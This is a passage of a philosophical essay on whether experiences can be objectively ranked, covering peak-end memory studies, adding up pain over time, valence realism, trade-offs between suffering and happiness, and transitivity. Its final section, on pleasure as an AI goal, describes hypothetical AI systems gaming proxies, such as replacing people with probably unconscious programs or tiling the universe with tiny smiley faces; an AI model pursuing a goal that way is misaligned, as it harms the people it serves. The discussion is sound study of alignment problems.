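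The researchers also hoped that better memories would bring more patients back for their next examination. Over about five years, 53 per cent of the extended group and 48 per cent of the ordinary group had another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found.

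### What memory leaves out

The peak-end rule is psychologists' name for the tendency to judge an episode by its most intense and final moments. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's later evaluations. The effect of duration was close to zero. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. This fits the 2003 trial, in which remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with the final pain. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that in a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much discomfort people remembered, while the total did not.

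The end may matter less outside the laboratory. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews some limits of the peak-end rule. One study found that the influence of peaks and ends faded somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, as people relied more on general knowledge of such events. The best predictor of how people judged whole days was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Tully and Meyvis argued in 2016 that people don't inherently give endings extra weight.

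The cold-water puzzle doesn't depend on who is right about endings. Suppose one episode is 60 seconds of pain at level 7, and another is the same 60 seconds followed by 30 seconds at level 5.

| | Total | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds at 7 | 420 | 7 | 7 |
| 60 seconds at 7, then 30 at 5 | 570 | 6.3 | 6 |

The longer episode has lower average pain, so people who neglect duration will remember it as milder, whether their memory follows the average or the peak and end.

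### Was the longer episode worse?

An objective subjectivist seems bound to say that the longer episode was worse, because she thinks pain is bad because of what it is like while it lasts. The first minute is the same in both episodes, and the second episode adds half a minute of further pain, which can't make the first minute hurt less. Daily Philosophy's *The Memories of Our Experiences* makes the same point about pleasure, using a recording of music that ends in a screech. The screech may spoil the listener's memory of the music, but it can't change how much she enjoyed the music while it was playing.

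This argument needs only the principle that adding a bad stretch to an episode, while leaving the rest as it was, makes the episode worse, so nobody has to add up numbers. Kahneman and his co-authors call this principle temporal monotonicity. Someone who rejected it in favour of the peak-end rule would have to accept strange results. If the water stayed at level 5 for an hour instead of half a minute, the peak-end average would still be 6, so by that rule an hour and a minute of pain would be less bad than a minute.

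A pluralist who thinks that variety can improve a series of experiences might also think that a painful episode is better if the pain eases off instead of stopping at its worst. But the easing would have to outweigh the extra pain. Nothing the students said suggested that they had found anything in the long trial that made up for that pain, and they didn't behave as though they wanted more of it.

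The case is more awkward for preference theorists. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he has no preference between them. A simple preference theory implies that neither toaster is the worse choice for him. The students forgot less, but they also chose from a memory that left out something important.

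Mill's test for comparing pleasures has the same problem, because the cold-water students knew both trials well and most preferred the more painful one. When researchers show people who have experienced neither trial records of a long and a short one side by side, they almost always choose the short, less painful one. If a preference theorist corrected the students' preferences by having them keep the length of each trial in mind, the students would presumably choose the short one too, and the obvious reason is that it hurts less.

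### Remembering is an experience too

But the objective subjectivist can't ignore memory, because remembering something painful can itself be painful. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues treat a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and stories that follow it as parts of one extended outcome. The same goes for a painful episode and later shudders at the memory of it.

In the example, the longer episode contains 150 more units of pain. Suppose remembering the short episode is unpleasant at level 1 and remembering the long one at level 0.5. Each second of remembering then hurts half a unit less after the long episode, so after 300 seconds the milder memory has offset the extra pain. Few people will spend five minutes in total brooding over a minute of cold water, but they may brood for much longer over a frightening operation, or dread having it again.

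So the longer episode can be worse while it lasts and still be the better one to go through, just as a toothache is bad in itself but can be worth having if it sends the patient to the dentist in time. A student who chose the long trial because he expected to be haunted by the short one wouldn't have made a mistake. But Kahneman and his co-authors found no sign that the students were reasoning this way. The students seem to have treated the milder memory as evidence that the episode itself had been milder.

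Doctors could therefore prolong a procedure so that patients remember it as less bad. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether they should, given that this causes more pain. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments don't create a serious ethical dilemma, though they may upset some ordinary assumptions about pain. An objective subjectivist would compare the extra pain with its effects. A minute of pain below level 2 is worth it if it brings someone back for an examination that catches a cancer early, but the evidence that it has this effect is weak.

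Prolonging a procedure also raises the question of consent. Kahneman and his co-authors expect that few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a future memory, although most who had tried both versions would choose the longer one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* analyzes the ethics of this practice. Someone can accept objective subjectivism about value and still think that the doctor should ask for the patient's consent before adding the pain.

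### What adding up moments assumes

The cold-water comparison is easy because one episode contains the other. To compare ten minutes of severe pain with half an hour of moderate pain, we need a way to combine intensity and duration. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would plot a person's pleasure over time as a curve. The amount of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line.

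Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin worked out what one has to assume for something like this to be correct. They start with three assumptions:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, makes no difference to the total.
- Making any moment feel better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole episode better.

Let *u*(*t*) be how good or bad the person feels at time *t*, with pains below zero. Given some technical conditions, they prove that the three assumptions hold if and only if we can rank episodes by the integral ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*. The function *v* converts each level of feeling into an amount of value. It never decreases as *u* increases, and *v*(0) = 0.

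The proof divides an episode into short slices of equal length. By the third assumption, each slice contributes to the total independently of the others, so the total is a sum with one term for each slice. Suppose only one slice is painful. Moving it later only shifts some neutral time from after it to before it, which makes no difference by the first assumption. A given pain therefore contributes the same amount whenever it occurs. As the slices get thinner, the sum approaches the integral.

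Even with this result, we can't just add up the raw ratings, because we don't know what *v* is. Suppose one procedure involves 10 minutes of pain at level 8 and another involves 30 minutes at level 4. The ratings add up to 80 and 120, so the second procedure is worse. But if level 8 is five times as bad as level 4, and we count a minute at level 4 as 4 units, the totals are 200 and 120, so the first is worse. This makes no difference in the cold-water case, where the longer episode is worse as long as level 5 is bad at all.

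To add the ratings as they stand, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin must also assume, in effect, that the steps on the scale are equal. Going from level 7 to level 8 for a minute must make things worse by exactly as much as going from level 0 to level 1 for a minute. They mention research in which people's reports of pain from electric shocks, for example, rise in an orderly way with the strength of the shock, and in much the same way from one person to another. This is evidence that the ratings track something, but it doesn't show that the steps are equal, since an orderly scale could still fit a wide range of severe pains into its top few levels.

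The zero point is easier to defend. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different temperatures can therefore produce the same neutral feeling. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think this feeling is distinctive enough to compare across times and even across people, and that the same is true of being neither pleased nor displeased. That seems plausible for a hand in water, but the neutral point may be harder to find in an ordinary afternoon that mixes pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

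### Do people use the same scale?

To compare different people's pain, we also need to know whether a 7 means the same to each of them. The 1996 colonoscopy study provides some evidence. An observer estimated the pain of 53 of its patients every minute, and these patients gave no ratings until afterwards. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later ratings, and the doctors' ratings of overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with them. If each patient had used the numbers in a completely private way, other people could hardly have predicted their ratings so well.

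But observers have to go by groans and grimaces. A patient who groans readily may also give high numbers readily, without feeling more pain than a stoic one. In the 2003 trial, women's pain ratings averaged 4.0 and men's 3.3. Perhaps the procedure hurt the women more, or perhaps the men were more reluctant to move the marker towards the end labelled "extreme pain". We can't tell which from the ratings. An objective subjectivist thinks there is a fact about who suffered more, but she needs another way to discover it.

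Even one person's use of a scale can change. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin assume that it stays constant across the episodes being compared, but admit that this is unlikely when comparing someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. The assumption is much safer for two dips in cold water within the same hour.

### Does the order matter?

Five minutes each at pain levels 2, 5 and 8 add up to the same total in reverse order, but most people would probably rather have the pain ease than grow. Kahneman and colleagues answer in *Back to Bentham?* that the momentary ratings should already include any effect of the order. How pleasant a strenuous afternoon walk is, for example, depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, so the same walk may get different ratings on different days. Similarly, people may feel relief as pain eases or fear as it grows, and these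 feelings affect how bad each moment is. On this view, once the ratings include such effects, the order makes no further difference to how bad the episode was.

A pluralist who cares about the shape of a series will disagree, and can point out that people's overall judgements depend heavily on whether things are improving. But the same kind of judgements led the students to choose more pain, so relying on them here would be risky. No experiment could show that order makes no difference to value, either. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin present their assumptions as standards for evaluating episodes, and they say explicitly that they aren't endorsing Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are all that should guide us. Their theory applies when someone has already decided that how people feel is what matters in a given choice, as an objective subjectivist has.

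### Can you be wrong about how good an experience is?

People are often wrong about how good an experience *was*. In *Accuracy of retrospective pain measurement in patients with chronic pain*, patients looking back over seven days rated their average, greatest and least pain higher than they had recorded day by day.

Such errors can also occur when people have nothing to remember. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read a list of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the sequence 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second is the first with five more minutes of discomfort. They had the ratings in front of them, so their mistake was in how they combined them. This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad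 it was on average, and then multiplying the answers. A student who said "90 seconds" and "about 6.3" would have given a total of about 570, whichever trial he wanted to repeat.

It is much less clear that anyone can be wrong about how an experience feels *now*. Suppose a nervous patient cries out when the dentist's drill touches a tooth with no working nerve. She says it hurts, but a minute later agrees that it was only vibration and fright. She may have mistaken fear for pain. But her fear may have made the vibration painful while it lasted, or the fear may have been as unpleasant as pain, so that she was wrong only about what to call it. It is hard to think of a case in which someone attends carefully to a feeling, sincerely finds it agonizing, and actually feels fine.

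Smaller errors are more plausible. The 11 students who reported little or no improvement as the water warmed may have felt no improvement, or their discomfort may have eased slightly without their noticing or moving the knob. Someone can know that his hand hurts without knowing whether the pain is at level 7 or level 6. People who think we know the badness of pain by introspection, such as Rawlette and Sinhababu, can accept this, because their arguments depend on our recognizing that agony is bad, which doesn't take much precision.

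### Valence without reports

The Qualia Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies consciousness, holds that there is an exact answer in every case. Closer to Truth's *QRI’s State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* describes the institute's view, called valence realism, that how good or bad an experience feels is a real, well-defined and measurable property of it. If the institute is right, each student's experience at the 75th second had a definite valence, whatever he did with the knob or said afterwards.

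Michael Edward Johnson, one of the institute's founders, has also proposed what the property is. The institute assumes that for every experience there is a mathematical object whose features match those of the experience. It takes this idea from integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness. According to Johnson's symmetry theory of valence, the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. An object is symmetrical if it can change in some way and still look the same, as a square does after a quarter turn. The theory concerns the symmetry of this object, not of what a person sees, so someone with a broken leg would be having a very asymmetrical experience even while staring at a perfectly symmetrical snowflake.

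Critics of the symmetry theory mainly object that it has hardly any evidence. Nobody can write down the mathematical object that corresponds to having one's hand in cold water, so nobody can check how symmetrical it is. Supporters therefore look for harmonious patterns in brain activity instead. Critics have asked for a simple experiment in which researchers scan people's brains during suffering and during peace, to see whether the proposed measure of harmony changes as the theory predicts. Supporters have pointed to recordings of people in blissful states of meditation, whose brain waves were unusually regular. But deep meditation also changes attention, breathing and much else, so many other theories could explain the same recordings.

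The theory does make at least one bold prediction, that a person would still feel good if researchers suppressed her brain's pleasure centres and produced harmonious activity by some other means. That result would be impressive, but the researchers would have to find out how she felt by asking her or watching how she behaved. Suppose instead that her brain activity was as discordant as the theory predicts for misery, while she smiled, asked for more and said she had never been happier. Valence realists can say that she might be wrong about how she felt, but almost everyone else would conclude that the theory was false.

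A scientific measure of valence could still correct people. People presumably trusted thermometers at first because they broadly agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later trusted them over their own hands. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm pail, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives its actual temperature. A device whose readings matched people's careful reports in thousands of clear cases might likewise show that a patient had underestimated last week's pain, or that two patients meant different things by "7". But the painfulness of a pain, unlike the temperature of water, doesn't exist apart from how it feels, so there must be a limit to how far such a device could overrule someone about what she is feeling at the time.

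Objective subjectivists can wait for such a device without accepting the symmetry theory, or even the claim that valence is exact. An objective ranking can leave two experiences unranked when they are close in value. There could be a fact about whether 90 seconds in painfully cold water are worse than the first 60 of them, even if there may be none about whether a stubbed toe is slightly worse than a bee sting.

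## One torment against many pleasures: how much happiness outweighs suffering?

Suppose kidnappers torture a man for a day, and this somehow gives many other people a pleasant afternoon they wouldn't otherwise have had. Any objective subjectivist will agree that each of these afternoons is better than the man's day. But the claim that happiness is better than suffering only ranks the two kinds of experience. It doesn't determine how many pleasant afternoons it would take for the torture and the afternoons together to be better than neither.

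Suppose the torture has an intensity of 100 and lasts 24 hours, or 2,400 units of suffering. A pleasant afternoon has an intensity of 3 and lasts four hours, or 12 units of happiness. If one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering, 200 afternoons balance the torture and 201 outweigh it. If suffering counts ten times as much, outweighing the torture takes more than 2,000 afternoons. Some philosophers think that no number of afternoons would be enough, and others think that their pleasantness counts for nothing.

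It also seems unfair that one man should suffer so that others can enjoy themselves. To set aside this unfairness, Rachels suggests asking whether it would be better for a single person to have all the experiences, one after another. He thinks the boundaries between people matter to rights and fairness but not to how good the experiences are. Many people would still refuse a day of torture followed by 201 pleasant afternoons, and their reason can't be that it is unfair to someone else.

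### Equal weight or extra weight?

If experiences are good or bad only because of how they feel, it is natural to give equal weight to equally intense pleasures and pains, because it is hard to see what else about a pain could make it count for more.

Defenders of equal weight have to explain why torture seems so much weightier than any pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes an evolutionary explanation, which it then argues against: an animal usually loses more potential offspring through a deadly injury than it gains through a success such as mating, so animals plausibly evolved to feel pain more strongly than pleasure. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, agrees that the worst pains of evolved creatures tend to be more intense than their best pleasures, though he thinks the underlying processes look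 fairly symmetrical in principle. So it might take a great many pleasant afternoons to outweigh torture simply because torture is so intense.

The drawback of this view is that enough pleasant afternoons always outweigh the torture. Even if the torture's intensity were a million instead of 100, two million afternoons would balance it, and the people of a large country could have that many in a day.

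Tomasik himself doesn't give happiness and suffering equal weight. He thinks that even if some minds could feel pleasures as strong as the strongest pains, preventing the pains would be morally urgent in a way that creating the pleasures would not. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes Karl Popper making a similar point, that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that we face no such appeal to make a contented man happier.

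The argument from urgency is persuasive about what people ought to do, but it may not show anything about value. A nurse should treat a patient in pain before cheering up a visitor who is already fine, and she can believe this without believing that a unit of pain is worse than a unit of pleasure is good. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard separates two questions that the argument conflates. The first is whether equal quantities of goods and bads contribute equally to how well a person's life goes, and the second is whether equal quantities of ill-being and well-being contribute equally to moral value. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Those who give suffering extra weight also have to decide how much, and the appeal for help gives no reason to choose ten times rather than three. If the weight is finite, enough pleasant afternoons will still justify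 the torture.

### When no amount is enough

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Many readers sympathize with the few citizens who leave. One might conclude that no amount of happiness could outweigh the child's suffering.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that this explains the sympathy. Leaving does nothing for the child, so the citizens who leave are probably refusing to take part in a wrong. He then imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, though rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Jamie Mayerfeld discussed an earlier version of the case, by William James, in *The Moral Asymmetry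 of Happiness and Suffering* (1996). He reported that he still had his intuition when nobody used the sufferer as a means.

Mogensen offers a better argument, which concerns whole lives and uses two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than *any* number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, the addition makes things worse if enough lives that are only just not worth living come with them.

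He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result.

A drab life is one that is only just not worth living. The premise is that some number *m* of tortured lives is worse than any number of drab lives. If one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of drab lives, we could replace the *m* tortured lives one at a time, each with *k* drab lives, and conclude that *m* tortured lives are no worse than *m* × *k* drab ones. This contradicts the premise, so even one tortured life must be worse than any number of drab lives.

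However many blissful lives are added, adding some number *n* of drab lives with them would make things worse overall. One tortured life is worse than *n* drab ones, so adding it with the same blissful lives would be worse still. Therefore, no amount of happiness can make up for a single tortured life.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, because the future will very probably contain at least one such life, and so it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody ever lived again. One could reply that the threshold for a tortured life might be so extreme that nobody will ever reach it, but then the conclusion would be nearly irrelevant in practice. One could also reply that we can have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the outcome is, but the objective subjectivist would still have to say that extinction would be better, even though we shouldn't bring it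 about.

Rejecting the premises also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Anyone who gives equal weight to equal intensity has to deny the premise about tortured lives, and so must prefer ten billion people in unbroken agony to some vast population whose lives are almost worth living. Anyone who denies the premise about drab lives must say that a few splendid lives can make up for any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen thinks this might matter to whether the world is good on balance now. There are about 20 billion chickens and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants. If their lives are slightly bad, together they could outweigh human happiness, unless no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh the best human ones.

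Risk raises a further problem. Sidgwick's contemporary Edmund Gurney held that torture is "incommensurable with moderate pain", so that any amount of torture is worse than any amount of moderate pain. Sidgwick replied that even very cautious people don't accept huge amounts of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. People also risk agony for pleasure, since anyone who drives to a restaurant slightly increases her chance of burning to death. Rachels answers that people tend to ignore small risks, so their behaviour may not reveal what they think about agony. That is true, but few people who noticed the risk would consider it a decisive reason to eat at home.

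### Is anything better than being untroubled?

Gloor (2017) holds in *Tranquilism* that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. By a craving he means a felt need for one's present experience to be different, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or the wish to take off uncomfortable shoes. The view draws on Buddhist thought and Epicurus. It implies that ecstasy is no better than calm, and that the pleasant afternoons don't offset any of the torture. The afternoons are an improvement only if the people would otherwise have been bored, worried or uncomfortable.

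Gloor asks you to imagine lying half asleep at three in the morning, warm and perfectly comfortable. You learn that if you walk through the cold for a minute, you can have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, though you will remember nothing afterwards. He thinks staying in bed would be perfectly fine. But a hedonist has to say that, other things being equal, you would be missing out on something very good.

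His best argument is that someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes, with no thought of pizza, doesn't experience her meal as inferior. Pizza seems better only when we compare the two meals from the outside. But it doesn't follow that the meals are equally good. The contented oyster doesn't feel that it is missing anything either, and a person can fail to notice that her experience could have been better, just as someone who has only heard a piano through a wall may not notice how much of the sound the wall blocks.

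Gloor also considers the joy of holding one's newborn child. He suggests that much of its appeal comes from what it means in the parent's life, and that the joy would seem less important if it rested on fake memories. An objective subjectivist can't readily agree, because she thinks a joy that felt exactly the same would be exactly as good.

Tranquilism preserves the claim that happiness is better than suffering, but only in the way that dreamless sleep is better than suffering. Gloor accepts that unconsciousness is as good as any experience. Judged by its experiences alone, a long, joyful life with one brief itch would then be worse than never having lived. Gloor softens this by allowing that other things, such as people's goals, may also matter, which he can do because he offers tranquilism only as a theory of how good experiences are. Someone who thinks that only experiences have value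 can't say that the joyful person's goals make that life better than never having lived, and would have to appeal to duties instead, such as a duty not to kill people who want to live.

### Finding zero

These disagreements depend partly on where the neutral point is. Suppose we ignored many small discomforts when we rated the pleasant afternoons 3, and the true neutral point is 2 units higher than we thought. Each afternoon is then worth only 1 unit an hour, or 4 in total, while the torture comes to 2,448. Balancing it now takes 612 afternoons instead of 200. If neutral is 4 units higher, the afternoons are slightly bad, so adding more makes things worse. Tranquilists in effect put neutral at the top of the scale.

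One way to find the neutral point between good and bad experience is to ask whether it would be better to be unconscious for the same length of time. Rachels describes his mildest pains as slightly worse than unconsciousness. But Gloor, following Torbjörn Tännsjö, points out that equating unconsciousness with a neutral experience is itself a judgement about value. Some experiences also may not have a place on a line from bad to good. *Notes on equanimity from the inside* describes a state of deep calm that didn't fit neatly on that line.

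"Equal intensity" is also unclear. We might call a pleasure and a pain equally intense if a fully informed person would be just willing to accept an hour of the pain for an hour of the pleasure. Then people who give equal weight to equal intensity are right by definition, at least about that person's trade-offs. Tomasik clearly means something else, since he thinks a pleasure could be as strong as a pain without having the same moral gravity. He might mean that both take over the mind to the same degree, much as a sound and a light could be equally hard to ignore. But then it is an open question whether two equally gripping experiences are equally important.

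Some of the dispute may therefore be about units. If one person says the torture is 100 units strong and counts tenfold, and another says it is 1,000 units strong and counts once, both will conclude that it takes 2,000 afternoons to balance it. The view that no amount of happiness is enough isn't just a different choice of units, because no finite intensity would give that result.

### Forty small steps

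That view faces a difficulty even when we leave happiness out. Suppose a series of pains begins with one hour at intensity 100, and each later pain is a tenth less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long.

| Steps | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 90 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 35 | 6 weeks |
| 20 | 12 | 120 years |
| 30 | 4.2 | 122,000 years |
| 40 | 1.5 | 125 million years (about a trillion hours) |

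Two hours of pain at intensity 90 seem worse than one hour at 100, and four hours at 81 seem worse than two at 90. If every such step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then the trillion hours of faint discomfort are worse than the hour of agony. Many people can't believe this, but to reject it consistently they must deny that every step makes things worse or that "worse than" is transitive.

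Someone who adds up suffering accepts that the faint discomfort is worse. If the intensities measure how bad each hour is, every step multiplies the total by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so after forty steps it is about 16 billion times as large. She can say that nobody can imagine 125 million years. Giving suffering extra weight makes no difference, because the same multiplier applies to every pain in the series.

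Rachels raises an objection to his own view, based on adding pains together. Suppose a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and a period of pain is exactly as bad as the sum of its three-second parts. A year contains about ten and a half million such parts (Rachels says ten billion, but the error doesn't affect the argument), so about 10¹³ years of mild pain must be worse than a year of agony. Rachels rejects this conclusion and denies that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, though he admits that he can't settle that comparison by intuition.

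Others deny that every step makes things worse, and they can do so without positing an infinite difference anywhere in the series. If badness rises with the seventh power of intensity, reducing the intensity by a tenth leaves 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the badness per hour. Doubling the duration brings this to only 96 per cent, so each step is a slight improvement. But if the duration instead grows a hundredfold at each step, as in one of Rachels's examples, every step makes things worse again. To resist every such series, they must hold that at some step *no* increase in duration makes up for a small reduction in intensity.

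In the comments on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, one participant defends such a gap by proposing that the brain sorts pain into about five distinct levels, with jumps like the change from liquid to gas. Another replies that if there are only a few levels, then for a hand in hot water there must be a temperature at which an extra 0.002 °C makes even a moment of pain matter more than any length of the pain just below it. Even if pain does come in distinct levels, it doesn't follow that a moment at one level outweighs any amount at the level below, since ice and water differ in kind and we can still compare their weights.

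Hajek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer a less drastic solution. They discuss a series of ever larger and less happy populations, and argue that some are only "almost better" than the ones before. "Almost better" isn't transitive, so a chain of such steps needn't lead to an improvement. They apply the idea to similar arguments, and here it would mean that some of the longer, milder pains are only almost worse than the shorter ones. This avoids a sharp cutoff, but it implies that at some step, twice as much of a barely milder pain isn't quite worse.

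### Giving up transitivity

Rachels and Larry Temkin accept that each step makes things worse and that the faint discomfort isn't worse than the agony, so they conclude that "worse than" isn't transitive. Rachels relies mainly on a shorter series of nine headaches, from five minutes of migraine to a day of much milder pain. Each headache lasts twice as long as the one before and is only somewhat less intense, so each seems worse than the last. He assumes that the person spends the rest of the day unconscious, so that a short headache doesn't leave her with a normal afternoon. Even so, most of the migraine sufferers he asked preferred the day of milder pain to the five minutes of migraine.

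*Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses an objection by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve that the general argument is invalid. If the reductions in intensity can keep shrinking, the series may never reach mild pain, however many steps it has. The forty-step version avoids this because every step removes a fixed tenth.

A more familiar objection is that someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each trade and end up back where she began, but poorer. Rachels replies that she can see this coming and refuse to trade, even for something better. He suggests that when all the options are available, she might have a special reason to avoid the one with by far the greatest pain. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* points out several ways to decide which option in such a series is best overall, all of them available whether or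 not one accepts transitivity. If so, being unsure which pain to choose is a weak reason to give up transitivity.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, constructs series that mix good and bad experiences. He argues that opponents of transitivity must then say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, unless they give up the idea of goodness altogether. This is a serious objection for objective subjectivists, because the one thing they were sure of about the ranking was that some experiences are good and others bad.

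Objective subjectivists can't use every explanation of how transitivity could fail. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, contrasts the view that an outcome's goodness depends on its internal features with the view that goodness is essentially comparative, so that it can depend on the alternatives. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, denies that the comparative view would undermine transitivity. Either way, an objective subjectivist should reject the comparative view, since she thinks that a pain is bad solely because of its own nature. She could follow Rachels and say that one pain is worse than another because of what both are like, though neither contains a fixed amount of badness. She would then keep objective facts about which of two experiences is worse but, as Rachels recognizes, lose a single ranking of all experiences from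 worst to best.

### Does the disagreement count against an objective ranking?

Sidgwick and Gurney had presumably both been in pain, and Gloor has presumably felt pleasure. If the ranking of experiences is objective, why do people who have had the same kinds of experience disagree so much about how to rank them?

Comparing torture with a very long, faint pain is hard partly because nobody has experienced both. No one has had a faint pain for 125 million years, and few people have been tortured. There could still be a fact about which is worse, even if introspection can't reveal it, just as there is a fact about how many grains of sand are on a beach.

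The disagreement about potatoes and pizza is harder to dismiss, because anyone can try both. Hedonists attend to their pleasure and find it good, while tranquilists attend to a calm moment and find that nothing could improve it. Sinhababu argued that we should distrust ways of forming moral beliefs that produce widespread disagreement, but he exempted introspection. If introspection also leads careful people to opposite conclusions about whether pleasure is better than calm, he has less reason to exempt it. He can say that tranquilists wrongly conclude that a moment is perfect because they have no complaint about it, but they can reply that he wrongly treats a craving for pleasure as evidence of its value.

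Gloor, a moral anti-realist, thinks people disagree because they emphasize different aspects of the same experiences, and someone who rarely has strong cravings may find tranquilism less appealing. On his view, neither side need be mistaken. His account explains the disagreement about rates of exchange at least as well as the hypothesis that there is a correct rate that most people have missed, so it is some evidence against a precise objective rate.

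It is much weaker evidence against an objective *order*. Hedonists, tranquilists and people who deny transitivity all think that the pleasant afternoon is better than the day of torture. An objective subjectivist could hold that this is a fact, and that it is also a fact that one afternoon doesn't make up for the torture, but that there may be no fact about whether 2,000 afternoons do. If there is no such fact, someone deciding whether to risk the torture for 2,000 afternoons can't find the answer in the value of the experiences alone.

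## A machine told to produce good experience: can the position serve as a goal for AI?

An engineer who wants a machine to bring about the best experiences has to decide what it will do when, for example, 2,000 pleasant afternoons come with a day of torture, even though a philosopher can say that there is no fact about whether the afternoons make up for the torture. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrate the engineer's problem with a "Golem Genie", which stands for a future AI with enormous power and no common sense. The genie gives you fifty years to write down a consistent set of moral principles and then enforces them to the letter throughout the universe, forever.

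Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a machine with an explicit formula for how good each state of the world is. Developers of today's language models don't usually write such a formula. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most prominent method, in which developers estimate from people's stated preferences which answers they will like and train the model to produce those. But a formula makes it easier to see what the goal leaves open. Suppose the engineer is a hedonist who adds up value over everyone, and she tells the machine to make *G* as large as possible:

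*G* = Σ *c*ᵢ ∫ *v*(*u*ᵢ(*t*)) d*t*

Here *i* ranges over every system, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the system is conscious and 0 if it isn't. The valence of its experience at time *t* is *u*ᵢ(*t*), and *v* converts valence into value, as in Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's ranking of painful episodes. The engineer has to supply *c*, *u* and *v*, and be right that value adds up in this way. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a suitable formula. He notes that she would face similar issues with justice, freedom or democracy.

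### Which systems count?

The engineer could mistakenly count things that feel nothing. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the transhumanist David Pearce debates Brian Tomasik. Pearce thinks ordinary digital computers will never be conscious because nothing binds their many small operations into a single experience. He compares them to the population of the United States, which wouldn't become one conscious subject however quickly its members signalled to each other. Tomasik thinks digital computers could do what brains do closely enough to count as conscious. If Pearce is right, a machine that replaced people with supposedly blissful programs would end those people's happiness and create none.

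Letting *c* be a probability would not make the goal safe. Suppose a program uses a millionth of the energy a person does and, if it is conscious, produces as much pleasure. Suppose also that the machine assigns only a 1 per cent chance to its being conscious. Spending the person's energy on such programs would then produce 10,000 times as much expected pleasure, so the machine would replace everyone with programs that, by its own estimate, almost certainly feel nothing.

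Counting too few systems is also dangerous. If the engineer sets *c* to 0 for all software, the machine could run billions of suffering programs while working and record no loss. The machine itself might be one of them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. To give her acceptable goals, a company repeatedly makes her anxious or afraid when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It also erases her memory and tests her for about ten million years of subjective time before letting customers use her. An objective subjectivist would have to count all that fear against building the machine.

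The company also finds that Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday. Bradley and Saad include systematic deception among the wrongs they discuss. An objective subjectivist can agree that deceiving Emma is wrong, but if Emma feels refreshed, the objective subjectivist can't easily say that the false belief makes Emma's life worse.

### Smiles in place of happiness

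Nobody can observe another being's valence directly, so the engineer needs to measure something that normally accompanies it. Bill Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known objection, as told in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), an AI is trained on examples of happy people smiling. At first it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. When it becomes clever enough to build things molecule by molecule, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Some people complain that this caricatures Hibbard, who didn't rely on smiles alone.

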